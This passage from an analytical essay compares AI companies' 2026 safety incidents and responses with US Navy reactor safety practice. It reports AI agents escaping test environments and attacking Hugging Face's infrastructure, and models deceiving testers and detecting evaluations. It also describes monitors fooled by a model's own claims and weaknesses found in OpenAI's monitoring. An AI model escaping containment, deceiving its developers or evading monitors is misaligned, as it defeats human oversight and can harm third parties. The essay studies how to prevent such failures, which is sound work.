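| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, July | Monitoring not switched on for these tests; unclear escalation | OpenAI, after its own alert and contact with Hugging Face | About eight weeks from the first sign | July 21 |
| Three Anthropic cases, from April | Test environment left open to the internet; little live monitoring | Anthropic, searching old records | About three months for the earliest | July 30 |
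| Fourth Anthropic case, January | The same | Anthropic, preparing files for METR | About seven months | September |
| OpenAI training run, September 20 | Faulty network setting | An automated monitor | 15 minutes | Late September, with more detail in November |

After July, OpenAI required monitoring on all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. It also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the September incident, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating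 its most capable models for 11 days, and that it now has a central control that can halt a run's output within 35 seconds.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until it had put new measures in place. It built software that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person, and it now asks outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

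### How much of this was about conviction

The people on call on June 27 let the test run, though they presumably worried about AI as much as their colleagues did. Anthropic similarly found that human reviewers in its training program had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. People who care about safety can make both mistakes, because a tired person with many alerts and no rule about when to stop will often guess that the latest alert is harmless. OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, as NASA did when it refused to bring its astronauts home on Starliner.

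Anthropic's work that spring is better evidence of the limits of conviction alone. From April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set strict conditions for each team to meet before going back. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. No regulator is known to have required any of this. Yet Anthropic wrote that "What this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by outside companies. The company also missed a gap in another safeguard. Its software meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons was off for about eleven months on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

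OpenAI's own tests come closest to separating the effect of formal controls from that of staff conviction. The same people, with the same beliefs, had put strong safeguards around the products that customers use and weaker ones around internal tests. The Knolls laboratory had a similar gap between its radiation controls and its asbestos controls. When OpenAI later reran the kind of evaluation that led to the July break-in, adding only the software and instructions from its public product cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran this comparison itself after the fact, and a simulated attack may not match a real one, but the difference is very large.

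Staff conviction deserves some credit for what Anthropic did afterward. The company searched hundreds of millions of records for failures that could only embarrass it, although no outsider is known to have traced the earlier break-ins to its models. A company that cared only about its reputation would have had good reason to search less thoroughly. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said that safety incidents hadn't prompted the decision, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

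But outside events prompted each company's first step. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and Anthropic began its search only after a rival confessed, much as the Charleston sailor came forward after hearing about the Air Force's cheats. Within weeks, members of Congress and state attorneys general were asking questions. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Conviction probably affected how quickly and fully the companies responded, but it wasn't how they learned that something was wrong.

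The remaining explanation is that the technology advanced faster than both culture and checks. The July agents used previously unknown security flaws, which no inspector could have listed in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of another model after it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. Anthropic says that designing tests that predict real behavior is an open research problem. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the company's most worrying case because it accepted the model's own claim that nothing was real. Regulators at Davis-Besse similarly relied on the plant's account of itself.

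Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, doubt that AI is so new. They trace many disasters to familiar causes, such as constant rushing, weak internal controls and compliance for show, and argue that concern about speculative AI catastrophes distracts people from these causes. Their first point fits Anthropic's cases well, since an open network connection is an old kind of mistake. Their second fits less well, because many worried researchers had predicted that models would act outside their instructions, and the companies still left some tests unmonitored. New technology therefore helps explain why OpenAI's barriers failed, but not why eight weeks passed between the first warning and an effective response.

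Competition may explain some of that delay, and some of the companies' reluctance to bind themselves. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). It did not say who would enforce the limits. The main measure it suggested is how well a model predicts text, and the figures it has published come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

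## Which Navy practices a frontier AI company could adopt

A frontier AI company can adopt many of the Navy's practices by itself, whereas OpenAI's capability limits would need other developers to agree to them. Recorded dissent, reports of small problems and resident inspectors would fit AI development with few changes. A second laboratory, a long-serving technical head and pay without performance bonuses would be much harder to copy, because Naval Reactors has a single customer, no competitors and technology that changes slowly.

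| Navy practice | Nearest AI equivalent | What it presupposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written recommendations with recorded dissent | Safety cases and risk reports | People who can object without being punished | A week or two for each major decision |
| Reports of small problems | Monitoring alerts and incident logs | An agreed idea of normal behavior | Staff to read thousands of reports |
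| Resident inspectors | Outside researchers working inside a company | Somebody with the power to act on their findings | Risk of leaks |
| A second laboratory as reviewer | Rivals testing each other's models | Two expert groups with one customer | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Outside review of new designs | Tests by outsiders before release | A design that stays the same long enough to review | Delay |
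| Long-serving technical head | A technical chief with a fixed term and the final say on large runs | Experience that stays useful for years | A bad one is hard to remove |
| Examined operators | Drills for the staff on call | Known right answers | A few hours a month per person |
| Contracts without performance bonuses | Cash pay for the people who approve runs | A customer who pays regardless | Staff lost to rivals |

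### Written dissent and reports of small problems

AI companies already write long safety documents, and they could copy the Navy's rule that a recommendation must include any dissent. So far the clearest written objections have come from outside the companies. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that do AI research. METR considered the report's survey on the use of Anthropic's models weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. But METR reviewed reports that Anthropic had already written, whereas Naval Reactors has to deal with a dissent before it acts.

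A procedure for recording dissent works only if people feel safe objecting. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right about that, such a procedure at OpenAI would record few objections, whatever the reason for the firings.

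AI companies' safety policies don't offer much reassurance about their risk culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published policies of 12 companies, and eight scored 10 percent or less on risk culture. Provisions for speaking up varied widely, with Anthropic's and those of the Emirati company G42 arguably the strongest. The study graded only documents, so a company with a thin policy could still have staff who speak up.

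Protecting employees who object would be harder for a company than appointing an official critic, but it may work better. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member played devil's advocate, with limited effect when the others saw the role as a formality. The Navy's procedure avoids this problem because the objector is an engineer who actually thinks the proposal is wrong.

The best objection to having engineers put warnings in writing is probably legal, because a plaintiff's lawyer would look for those warnings after an accident. Naval Reactors is a government office whose technical papers are mostly classified, so its engineers can be frank on paper at little risk. An AI company's lawyers may advise staff to raise worries by telephone instead, which would leave no written record. A law protecting such records, as some countries protect aviation safety reports, would help.

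Reports of small problems fit AI companies better. A company could sort events into the Navy's three orders. A model's blocked attempt to open a forbidden web address would be a deficiency, an agent that reached the internet but did no damage would be a near miss, and a break-in would be an incident that someone must report directly to the chief executive. Under this scheme, what OpenAI's internal team noticed in late May would have counted as at least a near miss, and managers would have had to review it about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

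The number of people needed to read reports depends on how many events the monitoring software flags. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its own incidents. If software flagged one in 10,000 of them, people would have about 48,000 reports to read. At ten minutes each, that is about 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four people. If it flagged one in 100, reading the reports would be a year's work for about 400 people.

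False alarms make this worse. Dietterich described a police force in South Wales that tried face recognition at 15 public events and got 2,451 false alarms while catching 234 wanted people, about ten for each correct one. He thought careful staff could handle that rate by checking every alarm, but an officer facing someone who might be armed could not. The situation of a person on call for a training run at three in the morning is somewhere between the two.

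A deeper objection to low-threshold reporting is that a model hiding its misbehavior would produce no small reports before a large failure. Monitoring software also has gaps. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. Low-threshold reporting is still worthwhile because it would have caught the failures companies had in 2026, but a lack of reports would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

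### Inspectors and reviewers from outside

Anthropic has gone furthest toward resident inspectors. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may tell them anything they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

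Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replied that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). The Navy's staffing supports his view. In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 140 field staff for the 5,500 people at its two laboratories, or about one for every 39. At that ratio, six inspectors would suit a company of about 240 people, and Anthropic has thousands. The comparison is a little unfair because field offices do other work too, but that doesn't explain so large a gap.

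Adding inspectors is easier than giving them enough authority. A Naval Reactors field representative can stop unsafe work and reports to a director who controls the site. METR reports to the public, which can't stop a company's work. Publication can still embarrass the company, but INPO's experience with Peach Bottom suggests that an executive willing to tolerate embarrassment can resist change for years.

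Inspectors also need independence from the company. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The results from Gujarat's factories suggest that this concern is justified. An evaluator may also hope for a job at the company, whereas the heads of the Navy's field offices look to headquarters for their next job. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period when people move between AI companies and auditors.

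OpenAI's outside assessors are further from being resident inspectors. As thezvi points out, they have no access to the company's internal messaging and can talk only to certain people. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though checking compliance is most of what a Navy field office does.

A company could also ask a rival to act as its second laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025 by running safety tests on each other's released models. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of INPO's advisory board recommends peer review across the industry. He concedes that few companies will lend out key employees or risk losing their secrets, but thinks enough worried engineers would join a review body that paid them well.

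Naval Reactors can have one laboratory check the other's calculations because it pays for both. AI companies that checked each other's work would have to show their methods to the competitors best able to copy them, and US antitrust law makes some kinds of cooperation between competitors risky. They might also share the same blind spots. An easier substitute is for a second team inside the company to repeat an important safety test without seeing the first team's results. The field seems to do little independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found no independent replication, outside audit or external test of the main claim in any of them. One person judged all the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28 percent, but it is unlikely to be higher.

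Outside review of new designs is harder to copy because AI models change quickly. The Navy has introduced a new reactor design about every two years, which gives reviewers time to study each one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They suggest that findings expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true, and that a major release or a serious incident trigger a new review.

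Reviewers of AI models also have less evidence to work with. Aviation regulators can ask that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion flight hours, because engineers know how aircraft parts fail and how often. Navaie thinks no such number makes sense for AI alignment, which lacks both failure rates and well-defined ways of failing. Reviewers of a new model therefore have to rely on tests, and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. This is a strong objection to treating outside review as a certificate of safety, but a weaker objection to having the review at all, since outsiders can still find faults that the company missed.

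### Leaders, operators and pay

A frontier company could appoint a technical head for a fixed term of, say, eight years, require that person's approval for every large run, and let only the board remove them. Few people have worked at such companies for eight years. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, was among the company's longest-serving employees when he left in 2026 after three and a half years (The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*).

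The case for long tenure is weaker in AI than in the Navy, because much of what an engineer knew about training models eight years ago is now out of date. Long tenure would still discourage risky shortcuts, as it does at Naval Reactors. Several AI companies are already led by long-serving founders with great personal authority, but unlike Rickover, these founders have to raise money and beat competitors. Copying his tenure and authority without his freedom from commercial pressure could make things worse, so a post modeled on his would have to be separate from the chief executive's.

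A frontier AI company could regularly examine the people who answer alerts during training and testing. Decisions by people in this role let OpenAI's evaluation continue on June 27. An examiner could replay a disguised version of the June 27 alert and see whether the person pauses the run. A two-hour drill every month for 100 people would take only 2,400 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. Large internet companies already do something similar. Kroll and colleagues describe "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately break parts of a live system to practice recovering.

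Unannounced drills are a better model for AI companies than the Navy's written exams. A drill still needs an agreed right answer, and in AI there may be one only for simple questions such as whether to pause. But nobody could write a fair exam on how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers. Exam questions would also become outdated quickly, and an overworked team might reuse old ones, as happened at Charleston.

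AI companies are least likely to copy Naval Reactors' approach to pay. Its laboratories earn a fixed fee, so they gain nothing by finishing early. Many employees of frontier companies own shares whose value depends partly on the next model's success. If a successful release would raise the share price by 20 percent, an engineer with $5 million in shares would give up a potential gain of $1 million by vetoing the run. A company could pay the few people with vetoes in cash instead, although some would leave for competitors that offered shares.

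Even that wouldn't remove the pressure on the company. Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion article that calls for delaying the company's planned share sale. If so, Anthropic must pay more than $400 billion whether or not it pauses. Shareholders have some reason for caution, since a serious accident could destroy the value of their shares. But they can't lose more than they invested, and the harm to everyone else could be much greater.

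### A training run decided the Navy's way

Suppose a company wants to start its largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model will practice tasks on simulated computers for three months. Under a Navy-style process, the engineer who will lead the run writes and signs a recommendation. The engineer is not allowed to ask the technical head beforehand whether it will be approved.

The recommendation explains what the run is for, how capable the model might become, which tools it can use, and what results would make the company stop. It also sets out what the staff will do if the company delays the run. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), an essay addressed to people at AI companies, argues that employees who don't know what will happen to them during a pause may fear losing their jobs and press the company to carry on.

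Five groups must concur, and each provides evidence from its own field.

| Group | What it must be satisfied about | Evidence attached |
|---|---|---|
| Training engineers | The run can stop quickly and restart from a saved copy | Log of a rehearsed shutdown |
| Security | The model can't reach outside systems | A recent test from inside the simulated computers, signed by someone outside the team |
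| Monitoring | Software will notice bad behavior and a person will respond | Results from planted escape attempts, and the duty roster |
| Task reviewers | The tasks don't reward cheating | Inspection of a random sample of tasks |
| Alignment researchers | Nothing in the current model's behavior makes the run too dangerous | All test results, including failures |

Together these documents would form a safety case. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and note that they can become long. A company should probably keep the main argument to a few pages and attach the records, so that the people who concur will read it.

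The technical head gets a copy of the document as soon as the run lead circulates it, before anyone has agreed. The product team and the resident inspectors also get copies. The product team has no vote, and the inspectors may comment.

Suppose the monitoring group planted 300 escape attempts and its software caught every one. By the calculation used for the Navy's reactor record, the software might still miss up to about 1 percent (3 divided by 300) of similar attempts. A model that tried 1,000 times during the run could then get past the software about ten times. The group accepts this risk only if the network also blocks the attempts, so its agreement depends on the security test.

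The security group finds that a contractor supplied a tenth of the simulated computers and that nobody has tested them from the inside. Its engineer refuses to concur. The run lead proposes starting without those computers, which is a substantial change, so the other four groups must review the recommendation again. This takes three more days, but the run is less likely to repeat the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents.

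An alignment researcher still objects because she thinks the tests rely too much on the model's own explanations of its behavior. She wants two more weeks to develop other tests. Her group's manager disagrees, but her dissent goes into the recommendation with the manager's reply, and the technical head has to hear both. The head approves only the first month and requires the new tests to be run before the second. The chief executive can overrule the head in either direction, but only with a written order that reaches the board the same day.

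Once the run begins, anyone on duty can pause it without permission, and so can the monitoring software. Only the technical head can restart it, a rule borrowed from the Navy's training reactors. A resident inspector with the same powers as the Navy's could also pause it. The company sets limits in advance, such as a number of unexplained escape attempts, and the run stops automatically if it reaches one.

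Fixing these limits beforehand is important because a pause is much harder to argue for once a run is going well. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at large internet companies, where managers agree on how much downtime a service may have. If the service exceeds the limit, engineers stop adding features until it is reliable again. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterward. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that a concern's effect on the outcome depends on whether the organization agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

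The process might delay the run by two weeks. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and leaving them idle for that long would cost about $67 million. The real cost should be much lower, since the chips can do other work and the groups can prepare most of the evidence while the engineers are still designing the run. The bigger problem is falling two weeks behind a competitor, which may happen with every large run.

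OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs come close to this process and would give several senior managers a veto, but outside review comes late. According to thezvi, METR's first assessment for OpenAI will use saved copies of the model and the monitoring records to examine misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The assessment may reveal failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, but it can't affect the decision to start that run.

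As with concurrence in the Navy, all five groups might share a mistaken belief, such as that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The dissenting researcher is the main protection against this, but only if she is right and keeps objecting.

### The dispute over transfer

For years, people have recommended that the AI field adopt the methods of high-reliability organizations. Dietterich's 2018 paper was mostly about organizations that use AI, such as hospitals and police forces. He argued that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. He also wanted AI systems to watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency, and to be able to halt operations. That idea was attractive when the systems were simple, but it is riskier now that models sometimes deceive the people testing them. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors urged the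 companies that build AI to develop a strong safety culture and learn from high-reliability organizations.

David Manheim, who has written about safety culture in AI, argues that culture and audits need each other. He thinks audits and standards help people improve if they care about safety, but turn into box-ticking if they don't. This makes culture both a complement to audits and a precondition for them. The precondition claim is too strong as a general rule, since random inspections reduced injuries at ordinary Californian workplaces where nobody had first tried to improve attitudes to safety.

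One skeptic, commenting in an online discussion of high-reliability organizations and AI companies, predicted that companies would adopt expensive procedures that don't fit AI research and then get used to ignoring them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger launch. The commenter did expect a culture of honest reporting to carry over, along with the airlines' practice of training junior crew to challenge a captain. But the commenter also thought nuclear plants were easy to run safely, which the Soviet navy's record contradicts.

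Kroll and colleagues worry instead that managers will treat culture as something they can install. "Culture is not an operating system", they write. In their view, a good culture makes it acceptable for a junior person to stop the work, but the culture doesn't stop the work on its own. They also warn that documents can become expensive rituals when nobody uses them to make decisions.

AI differs from naval reactors in four ways that affect these arguments.

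The skeptics' best point is that AI has no settled engineering theory. Reactor designers can calculate how a core will behave, whereas AI developers mostly find out how a model behaves by training it. Hendrycks et al. made the same comparison but took it as a reason for more caution. This lack of theory weakens any practice that needs a right answer in advance, such as detailed technical requirements, written examinations and design reviews. It weakens recorded dissent, incident reports and inspection much less, because these can uncover what nobody knew. It is also irrelevant to some of the worst failures of 2026, such as test environments left open to the internet, which a Navy-style inspection with signed test records could have caught.

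**Rapid change.** The essay on organizational difficulties cites a group of five Iowa hospitals that reported a large fall in serious safety events after eight years, although its author wasn't sure whether to believe the figures. If a change of culture takes eight years, it will come too late for models that arrive every few months. Manheim adds that safety cultures usually grow around routines for present dangers, while most of the dangers he expects from AI are rare or still to come. His objection is partly weaker since the incidents of 2026, because companies now have real failures to practice on. Kroll and colleagues point out that large internet services change constantly and still run very reliably, so rapid change doesn't make discipline impossible. But those services can learn from many small outages, whereas an AI company may not get to learn from a catastrophe.

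Robinson also argues against learning by trial and error, which he thinks "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants companies to hire safety experts from industries that already manage dangerous systems. INPO did this when it recruited former nuclear Navy officers, and an AI company could do it within a few months. The new hires would at least know what a working inspection looks like, though they would need time to learn the technology.

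**Commercial rivalry.** Manheim observes that airlines and nuclear operators accept that a safety problem stops everything, while AI companies don't. Kroll and colleagues think a company can bind itself where safety also serves its business, as when it prevents downtime, but that outsiders must bind it where safety conflicts with its interests. Delaying a training run is an example of such a conflict. The mixed results of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program also suggest that outside constraints are needed in these cases. Rivalry also limits how much a careful company can achieve alone, since researchers who dislike its procedures can take their knowledge to a competitor.

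Frontier AI companies have no single regulator. The Navy's inspectors are effective because the director backs them, and INPO's are effective partly because a federal agency can close a plant. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that a serious accident at one AI company would hurt them all, as it would have for the nuclear utilities, and that AI companies could likewise police themselves. It acknowledges that model weights, the files that contain a trained model, are much easier to hide than a nuclear plant. INPO's adviser, writing in the Los Angeles Times, thinks that industries regulate themselves less from altruism than from fear of disaster and harsher government rules. He fears that the American government may no longer be able to threaten AI companies credibly with such rules. If so, the companies that most need inspectors will be able to refuse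 them.
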